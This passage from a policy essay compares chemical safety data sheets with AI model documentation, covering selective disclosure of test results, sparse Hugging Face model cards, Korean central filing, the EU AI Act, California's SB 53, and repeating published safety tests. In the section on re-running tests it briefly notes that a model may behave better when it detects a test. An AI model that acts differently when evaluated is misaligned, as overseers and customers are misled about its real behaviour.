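| Terms of use | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Risks the company considered | 9 |
| Results of its risk tests, published at release | 4 |
| Results of tests of whether its safeguards work | 3 |
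| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for this pattern. Good results on ability tests help sell a model, while a published risk could help a customer who sues. Every company published its terms of use, which can help it defend itself in court. No company published how much the test questions overlapped with the training data, which would show how far a model's high scores might be due to training on those questions.

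These figures allow the comparison that Brody and colleagues could not make for chemicals. Four companies published both risk and ability results, eight published only ability results, and none published only risk results. If each of the eight had been equally likely to publish either kind alone, the chance of all eight publishing ability results would have been one in 256.

The imbalance is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but companies are not necessarily hiding results. Ability tests are often standard and easy to run, and some companies may not have tested for risks at all. But a company that tests only what it can advertise is still acting on its commercial interest, much like a chemical supplier that never checks whether its products cause cancer.

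Developers would normally know many of the missing facts, such as the amount of computing power they used, so inability to supply them does not explain the gaps well either. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues conclude that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

That choice seems to depend partly on the customers. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers and 23 for the two that sell mainly to consumers. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of its risks and has reason to ask about them. IBM advertises the trustworthiness of its models to such customers, so its score of 95 is also consistent with commercial interest, which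 in this case favours openness.

### Eighteen popular model cards

Many developers on Hugging Face have no such customers, and the evidence from their model cards is different. *Learning From the Best* compares popular and unpopular models among 66,909 hosted there in February 2026. The researchers also read a sample of 18 popular cards, with ten from the most downloaded tenth of the models, ten from the most liked tenth, and two in both groups.

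A keyword check found text on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of the 18 cards. The card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, an image generator, covers misuse, unsuitable uses, limitations and bias. Seventeen cards included example code, and 16 linked to GitHub, where developers share code. The 18 cards had a median length of about 1,040 words, more than twice that of popular cards in general, so the six without text on use or risks were not all very short.

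The result is only a rough estimate of how common such text is. Even if the sample were random, 12 out of 18 would be consistent with a true rate of about 44% to 84%. Fewer than 12 cards may describe risks, because the keyword check would also count a card that mentioned only the intended use. The check also cannot distinguish specific text from a stock disclaimer.

Developers may document code more readily than limitations for commercial reasons, since working code attracts users and a list of faults may put them off. But code is also easier to write about, because the developer already has it. In the 2022 survey of Hugging Face, the most downloaded models were more than twice as likely as models in general to have a limitations section. If developers left out limitations mainly to protect a model's popularity, we would expect popular models to include them less often, since they have more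 to lose.

### Neglect or self-interest

Neglect explains most of the gaps in safety data sheets better than self-interest does. Suppliers get telephone numbers wrong as well as cancer warnings, and some leave out mild hazards while stating serious ones. Self-interest probably matters more in close calls when suppliers classify their own chemicals, because a lenient judgement can be profitable and still look reasonable. Suppliers also gain little by looking for missing warnings. A few may conceal hazards deliberately, but the published audits cannot identify them.

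For the large AI companies, selective omission is the better explanation. They have the staff to write full reports, and they publish results from ability tests much more often than from risk tests. Similarly, American public agencies that used the GovAI Coalition's form found that suppliers often treated it as marketing.

The people who upload most models to Hugging Face have less commercial reason to leave out hazards. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model with an empty limitations section usually has nothing to sell and probably never tested for limitations.

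## Which remedies worked for chemicals and which could work for AI

Governments have tried six main remedies for faulty safety data sheets: a fixed order of headings, official lists of hazards, coordinated inspections, joint work between inspectors and industry, central filing with an authority, and machine-readable exchange. Nobody seems to have tested any of them by applying it to some suppliers but not to other, similar ones. OSHA acknowledged in 2004 that nobody had ever comprehensively studied the sheets' accuracy, because doing so would be slow and costly. The evidence for each remedy is therefore mostly indirect.

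### A fixed order of headings

Regulators standardized the headings so that readers could find information quickly and notice gaps. The American experience suggests that the format had to be compulsory. OSHA accepted the voluntary sixteen-section format for years, but some manufacturers never adopted it, and OSHA concluded that the sheets were inconsistent. In Europe, where the format was compulsory, ECHA's *REACH-EN-FORCE 2 Project Report* noted improvements in format and availability, though inspections probably contributed.

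In 2012 OSHA estimated that moving to the GHS would cost American companies about $201 million a year. About $22.5 million of this was for reclassifying chemicals and rewriting sheets and labels, and most of the rest was for training workers and for managers' time. OSHA had earlier rejected a second, simpler sheet for workers because it would have doubled the paperwork and the label already summarised the hazards.

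### Official lists of hazards

Harmonised classifications address suppliers judging the same evidence differently or too leniently. In Clearya's check, European sheets omitted a required warning of reproductive harm less than half as often as American sheets. The EU's list of these classifications may explain part of the difference, but European suppliers also face different inspections. No study has compared a substance's sheets from before and after the EU listed it.

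A list does not guarantee that suppliers will use it. In the 2019 review, ECHA found sheets that omitted the harmonised classifications of ingredients, though the list made these omissions easy to prove.

The main drawback is the demand on experts' time. SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026) reports that ECHA considers its scientific committees' increased workload a limitation of the current system.

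OSHA planned a cheaper version in 2004. It would choose some chemicals and list the words and phrases that an accurate sheet for each should contain. Inspectors would report any sheet that lacked them, and the manufacturer would have to correct it and tell OSHA what it had done. OSHA also recommended quickly comparing sheets with the International Chemical Safety Cards, which experts had reviewed for more than 1,300 substances. There seems to be no published count of the sheets corrected under this plan.

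Such a check needs agreed wording. One study of toluene diisocyanate, a chemical that can cause asthma, counted a sheet as inaccurate if it warned of "respiratory sensitization" but did not mention occupational asthma, although OSHA accepted either term. The standardized hazard statements in the GHS avoid this problem.

### Inspections and penalties

Inspections are the only remedy that can address every kind of fault, provided the inspector reads the contents. They help the companies that inspectors visit. According to ECHA, inspectors in the 2023 project took steps to bring the faulty sheets they found into compliance. The effect on the sheets of uninspected companies is less clear, because the European projects measured different things and had no comparison group.

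European inspectors mostly give advice. ECHA's *Enforcement project calls for improved safety information to protect workers* (2018) reports that 898 inspections of extended safety data sheets found 296 infringements and led to 665 enforcement measures. Of these measures, 69% were verbal or written advice, 16% were administrative orders and 4%, or about 27, were fines. In 2023 inspectors again relied mainly on written advice, though they referred a few cases to prosecutors. The European record therefore provides little evidence of what heavy penalties would achieve.

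The American record does not fill this gap. In the 2003 fiscal year, OSHA issued over 7,000 citations under its Hazard Communication Standard, with penalties totaling over $1.3 million, or roughly $190 per citation. Most of the citations were not about the accuracy of a data sheet.

Inspectors can also check only a small part of the market. The 2023 project covered 2,528 sheets in a year. At that rate, inspectors would need more than 250 years to check one sheet for each of the 650,000 hazardous products that OSHA estimated were in American workplaces.

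Customers could do some of the checking. On ECHA's podcast, Marko Sušnik of SMEunited, which represents small businesses, argued that a chemical with a faulty sheet is "basically broken" and that the buyer should complain, but inspectors in REF-5 found that few buyers complained.

### Inspectors and industry together

ECHA's Forum set up the working group behind the 2019 review to deal with faults that inspections alone had not corrected. The group made recommendations to industry associations, which were to report every year from 2019 on their progress in carrying them out. It suggested, for example, that the associations list typical uses in each industry so that suppliers would not have to guess how customers used their products.

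In Textination's *Compliance of safety data sheets* (2024), Suleiman lists this dialogue with industry among the reasons for better compliance, but he does not separate their effects.

In the 2019 review, the emergency telephone number was often missing or inadequate, and ECHA recommended a campaign to explain it. In 2023 this was no longer among the most frequent faults under heading 1, which hints at improvement. But suppliers now also had to state a new code for each mixture, and missing codes may have become more common than bad telephone numbers. ECHA could check whether the telephone numbers improved by repeating the 2019 review with the same checklist.

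Joint work needs few resources compared with a new law, mostly the time of inspectors and association staff. It depends on associations being able to reach their members, and it is unlikely to change the behavior of a supplier that profits from a false sheet.

### Central filing in South Korea

South Korea has required safety data sheets since 1996, but at first suppliers gave them only to customers and decided for themselves which ingredients to keep secret. In *Improvement Plan for Material Safety Data Sheet Policy*, Shim and Ahn (2023), who both work for the labour ministry, describe these early sheets as very unreliable. The government tightened its chemical laws after disinfectants for household humidifiers killed people. Health authorities confirmed in 2012 that the products had caused lung damage.

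According to Bergeson & Campbell's *K-OSHA Amendments Effective January 16, 2021* (2020), the law also requires companies to get approval to keep ingredients secret. The Korea Occupational Safety and Health Agency (KOSHA) reviews the requests. Since January 16, 2021, manufacturers and importers have had to file their safety data sheets with the authorities. For products already on the market, the filing deadlines ran from January 2022 for the largest volumes to January 2026 for the smallest.

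In 2022, cleaning agents containing toxic substances poisoned 30 workers at three companies. Shim and Ahn explain that buyers prefer products without toxic substances because these bring extra duties, such as health examinations and workplace air testing. Some manufacturers therefore mixed in toxic ingredients, falsified the safety data sheet or called the ingredients secret, and sold the product as environmentally friendly. This is much better evidence of deliberate concealment than the audits of missing warnings.

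In the same year, the ministry checked companies that made or imported large quantities of chemicals. Half of them had violations, according to CIRS's *South Korea's MoEL Conducted MSDS Self-check*.

The poisonings and violations do not prove that central filing failed. The makers of the cleaning agents may not have had to file yet, since the ministry gave companies that mix existing ingredients until 2026. There is also no comparable violation rate from before 2021.

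The Korean case shows that a filing requirement needs enforcement. Shim and Ahn report that the maximum fine for a false sheet was 5 million won, less than $4,000, and that suppliers could earn more than this by falsifying a sheet. If the authorities catch one false sheet in ten, the maximum fine costs the supplier an average of only 500,000 won per false sheet. To deter a supplier that gains 5 million won from each one, the fine would have to exceed 50 million won.

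The ministry had also lost its power to order corrections to data sheets. Legislators deleted the old provision, intending to merge it into a general power to order improvements, but limited that power to buildings, machinery, equipment and raw materials. So in 2023, even when the authorities knew a sheet was false, they had no legal basis for ordering the supplier to change it. Shim and Ahn proposed restoring the power, banning the sale of products with false sheets, and making falsification a crime.

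KOSHA later reviewed the filed sheets. In late November 2025 it told companies to correct and refile deficient ones by 16 January 2026, according to APA Engineering, which advises companies on such rules. The faults included missing supplier details, incomplete toxicological information and sheets that were not in Korean. The filing system had accepted sheets in the wrong language without checking them. But because the sheets were all in one place, KOSHA could review them without visiting companies. Counting the same faults again a year or two after this review would be the best available test of whether central filing improves quality.

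Filing was expensive, and business groups from several countries complained. Some mixers had to file before the makers of their ingredients did and so lacked the information they needed. The ministry gave these mixers more time. Importers often could not obtain full recipes from foreign manufacturers, so the ministry let them submit a manufacturer's letter instead of details of the ingredients not classified as hazardous. Researchers had to wait for approval to keep ingredients secret in samples whose composition kept changing. Shim and Ahn proposed exempting small quantities for research from the secrecy review.

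Europe also has central files, though not of the sheets themselves. SpecialChem reports that companies do not update their REACH registrations promptly enough, so filing a document does not keep it current, but it does give inspectors something to compare with the sheet. Poisons.ie's *Enforcement authorities will check poison centre notifications in 2025* describes plans to check notifications along with labels and, where needed, safety data sheets. The resulting project found contradictions that an inspector with only the sheet would have missed.

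### Machine-readable exchange

With machine-readable exchange, a supplier sends the contents of a sheet as labelled data. A paint manufacturer's software can then copy a new flash point for xylene into its own records without anyone retyping it. This should reduce copying errors and delays, but nobody seems to have measured them before and after. Suppliers already submit poison centre notifications in a machine-readable format, and some notifications still contradict the sheet. The exchange would also spread a supplier's mistake faster. Companies have to pay for compatible software and agree on codes, which is harder for small firms.

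In Europe, a supplier that has given the authorities the full composition of a mixture can keep the recipe secret from its customer by providing a code instead. The customer puts the code in the notification for its own product, and a poison centre can use it to look up the ingredients. AI developers could use a similar code when a company builds a service on a model whose training data are secret.

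### What AI law and standards require

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers to document new general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

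The EU Act's extra safety duties start at 10²⁵ operations, but its basic documentation duties apply to general-purpose models well below that. Chae and colleagues write that the EU Act and California's law apply primarily to models above certain thresholds of computing power, which for the EU is true only of the extra safety duties. The Act does exempt developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, from preparing the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The law therefore does not cover many of the emptiest cards on Hugging Face.

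The EU's Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, contains a Model Documentation Form that developers can use to meet the basic duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show compliance in another way. In the form, developers record details such as the model's size, licence, intended uses, training data, energy use and the earlier models it depends on. The form marks which answers are for authorities and which are for companies that build on the model. But it has no field for test results or known hazards, which are the most important part of a safety data sheet. For models with systemic risk, signatories send the AI Office a separate safety report, which their customers do not automatically receive.

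California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, stating its intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, so it does not cover a transcription model that often gets a regional accent wrong.

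SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A developer may remove trade secrets from the published text but must describe what kind of information it removed, much like a chemical supplier that writes "trade secret" under heading 3. Only the larger developers face penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that maximum is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum under the EU Act is at least 3%.

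The draft standard from the consortium run by NIST is voluntary. Bajcsy and Keyrouz used the September 2025 version, which has separate templates for data sets and models. The organisers intend to pass the draft to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A voluntary standard could still matter if a law or a large customer later refers to it, as happened with the sixteen headings of the chemical safety data sheet.

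| Document | Who may see it | Who must keep it current | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety data sheet | Every professional customer | The supplier | Chemical and workplace inspectors |
| EU technical documentation | The AI Office and national authorities, on request | The model's developer | The AI Office |
| EU information for companies that build on a model | Those companies | The model's developer | The AI Office |
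| EU summary of training data | The public | The model's developer | The AI Office |
| California transparency report | The public | The developer, with each new or substantially modified model | No routine inspector; the Attorney General can sue |
| NIST consortium's draft | Whoever the developer chooses | Nobody by law | Nobody by law |

The supplier of a drum of solvent must give the buyer a safety data sheet, even if the buyer is a workshop that only uses the solvent to clean tools. The EU's rules for general-purpose models don't entitle a company that only uses a finished AI product to equivalent information. If a city buys a service that sorts photographs of damaged property, the company selling the service may receive information about the underlying model, but the city does not. The Californian report reaches more readers but covers very few models.

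Another gap concerns modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most fine-tuning uses far less. European chemical law is stricter, because a paint manufacturer must classify its paint no matter how little work the mixing took.

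### What could replace a harmonised classification

The EU AI Act already has something like a fixed hazard list. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer may argue otherwise. The Commission can also designate other models and must publish a list of those with systemic risk. As with a harmonised classification, the supplier cannot remove the label on its own. But the label is like the word "hazardous" without a hazard statement, because a buyer cannot learn from it whether the model gives dangerous medical advice, helps people to make weapons or writes insecure code. The amount of computation used in training is also only a rough guide to danger.

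A more useful list would give test results. An authority could test the most widely used base models and publish an entry such as "version 2.1 answered 14% of requests for help with poisoning someone", with the date and the name of the test. Every supplier of that version would have to include the entry in its model card. Experts would only have to agree that the test measures something worth knowing, not on how high a figure is dangerous, because a hospital and a games company could each set their own limit.

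The developer of a derivative model would have to include the parent's entry in the model's card and state whether anyone had repeated the test on the derivative. This would prevent the most misleading kind of copying, in which a developer presents the parent's result as its own. Since one base model can have more than a hundred descendants, a few entries could inform the users of many models.

The chemical list's weaknesses would be worse in a similar list for AI models. A finding about benzene can stay valid for decades, while a result for an AI model may matter for only a year. Developers could train their models on the test questions unless the authority kept some of them secret. The committee that maintained the list would probably have even more work than ECHA's scientists, and buyers might take a missing entry as a sign that a model is safe.

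OSHA's 2004 plan suggests a more modest start. An authority could choose fifty popular models, list the facts that an accurate card for each should contain, and ask the developers to correct cards that lack them. A small team could do this without an agreed hazard test.

### Running the tests again

Repeating a test on an AI model is usually much cheaper than repeating a toxicological study. The OECD's standard cancer study in rats lasts two years and uses at least 400 rats, with 50 males and 50 females at each of three doses and the same number unexposed. An inspector cannot order one for every doubtful sheet. If an AI test has 1,000 questions and the model answers each with 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the answers cost $20 at a price of $10 per million tokens. Repeating that test is closer in expense to measuring a chemical's flash point than to running a cancer study.

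The inspector can also calculate how strong the evidence from a test is. Suppose a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, according to its card. If this is true, it will answer about 20 of 1,000 such requests. The chance that it will answer 40 or more is less than one in ten thousand, so that result would be strong evidence that the claim is false. A test with only 100 requests would cost less but provide much weaker evidence. The inspector would expect two answers, and the chance of getting four or more is about one in seven even if the claim is true.

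To repeat a supplier's test, the inspector needs to know which version of the model the supplier tested, with which questions and settings. In 2018, Arnold and colleagues proposed a FactSheet in which suppliers would explain how a third party could verify the performance figures and whether suitable public tests exist. Chae and colleagues found that developers often give only general warnings, such as that a model may produce harmful content, without describing how they tested the model.

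The EU's AI Office has the legal power to evaluate a general-purpose model, or to appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model for the evaluation.

Some AI tests are much more expensive than the $20 example. To find out whether a model helps novices with laboratory work, researchers may need to recruit many people and supervise them for weeks. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. The supplier of a hosted model could give the inspector a better version than its customers get, though the inspector could reduce this risk by using an ordinary customer account.

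Repeating a test can show that a published result is wrong, but not reveal a hazard that nobody thought to test for. If inspectors checked only published claims, suppliers could also avoid trouble by publishing fewer. The form should therefore require suppliers to state which safety tests they ran, including those with bad results.

### Which remedy fits which fault

Selective omissions by large AI companies and empty model cards on Hugging Face need different remedies. A better template will do little to change a company that publishes its good results and leaves out the bad ones. That company needs a duty to disclose, readers who can check what it publishes, and a penalty larger than what it gains by leaving results out. A student who uploads a fine-tuned model needs a form that takes ten minutes to fill in, and fines would probably just lead to fewer uploads.

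| Fault in AI documentation | Remedy that fits best | What it would leave unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| A parent model's safety claims copied to a derivative | An official entry for the parent, which the derivative's card must label as the parent's | How fine-tuning changed the model |
| Vague or empty sections | A few fixed questions that ask for specific tests, with inspection of the answers | Hazards that no question covers |
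| Documents that are out of date | Machine-readable version numbers, so a program can find cards older than their models | New misuse of an unchanged model |
| Bad results that a large company leaves out | Filing of all safety tests with an authority, repeated tests and substantial fines | Tests the company chose not to run |
| Gaps left by hobbyists and small developers | Joint work with Hugging Face and the makers of model-building software | Developers who ignore the prompts |

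Hugging Face could do for AI models what industry associations and software companies do for chemicals. It already provides the model card template, and it could ask for the parent model, the tests and the date before publishing a new model. Experience with chemical safety data sheets suggests that it should not fill in a default answer such as "not relevant".

### Whether forms and outside checks should be compulsory

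The main objection to compulsory forms is that suppliers learn only to fill in the boxes. The chemical record partly supports this, since suppliers became good at providing sheets with the right headings, but many sheets still contained vague advice and wrong classifications. Critics could also cite the Korean filing system, which collected sheets for nearly five years before KOSHA announced the results of its review. A completed form may even do harm if a busy reader takes it as proof that somebody has checked the product.

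The evidence partly supports the common view that inspection determines the quality of safety data sheets and the form only makes inspection possible. Suppliers improved most on what inspectors can see at a glance, such as the language and the headings. They improved less, if at all, on classifications, which take expertise to check. But Europe has combined compulsory forms with inspection of their contents since 2011, and about a third of the sheets still failed in 2023. Either the inspections were too rare and too lenient, or some faults come from a lack of knowledge that inspectors can't supply.

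Voluntary documentation has not avoided empty answers either. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to start as voluntary because suppliers and customers still had to agree on the contents and developers needed freedom to innovate. They relied on competition to reward openness. Chae and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and related subjects. They conclude that demand does not drive disclosure and that some basic information should be compulsory. They counted keywords in model cards on a platform where most models are free, so their finding is weak evidence about businesses that pay for AI services. The large companies that sell mainly to businesses disclose more.

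Arnold and colleagues were more cautious about compulsory outside checks. They argued that such checks suit mature industries, where people are confident that the requirements make products safer. In a young industry, compulsory validation against untested requirements "may unnecessarily stifle" development. A small developer might have to pay a laboratory to certify its model against a test that proved meaningless, while a large competitor could afford the fee. They expected outside certification only where the stakes are highest, as with children's toys, and otherwise preferred definitions precise enough for customers to repeat the tests themselves. They also cited the opposing view that industry's voluntary efforts should not hinder legislation.

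Their argument is strong against making every model pass an official safety test before release, but much weaker against checking whether a supplier's published claims are true. If a card states that a model refused 98% of dangerous requests in a named test, an inspector can repeat the test without deciding whether 98% is safe enough, or even whether the test is a good one. The supplier chose the test, so the check does not impose an immature standard on it. For a supplier that reported its results honestly, the main burden would be the time needed to give the inspector access.

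A law could therefore start with a short compulsory form and random checks of the answers, and reserve certification for uses such as medical diagnosis. The law would also need a way to change the questions. Bajcsy and Keyrouz warn that AI documentation templates lag behind practice because developing standards through workshops takes so long. The UN revises the GHS about every two years, which is probably too slow for AI, but questions about the supplier's name, the model's version and the tests it underwent should stay useful for much longer.
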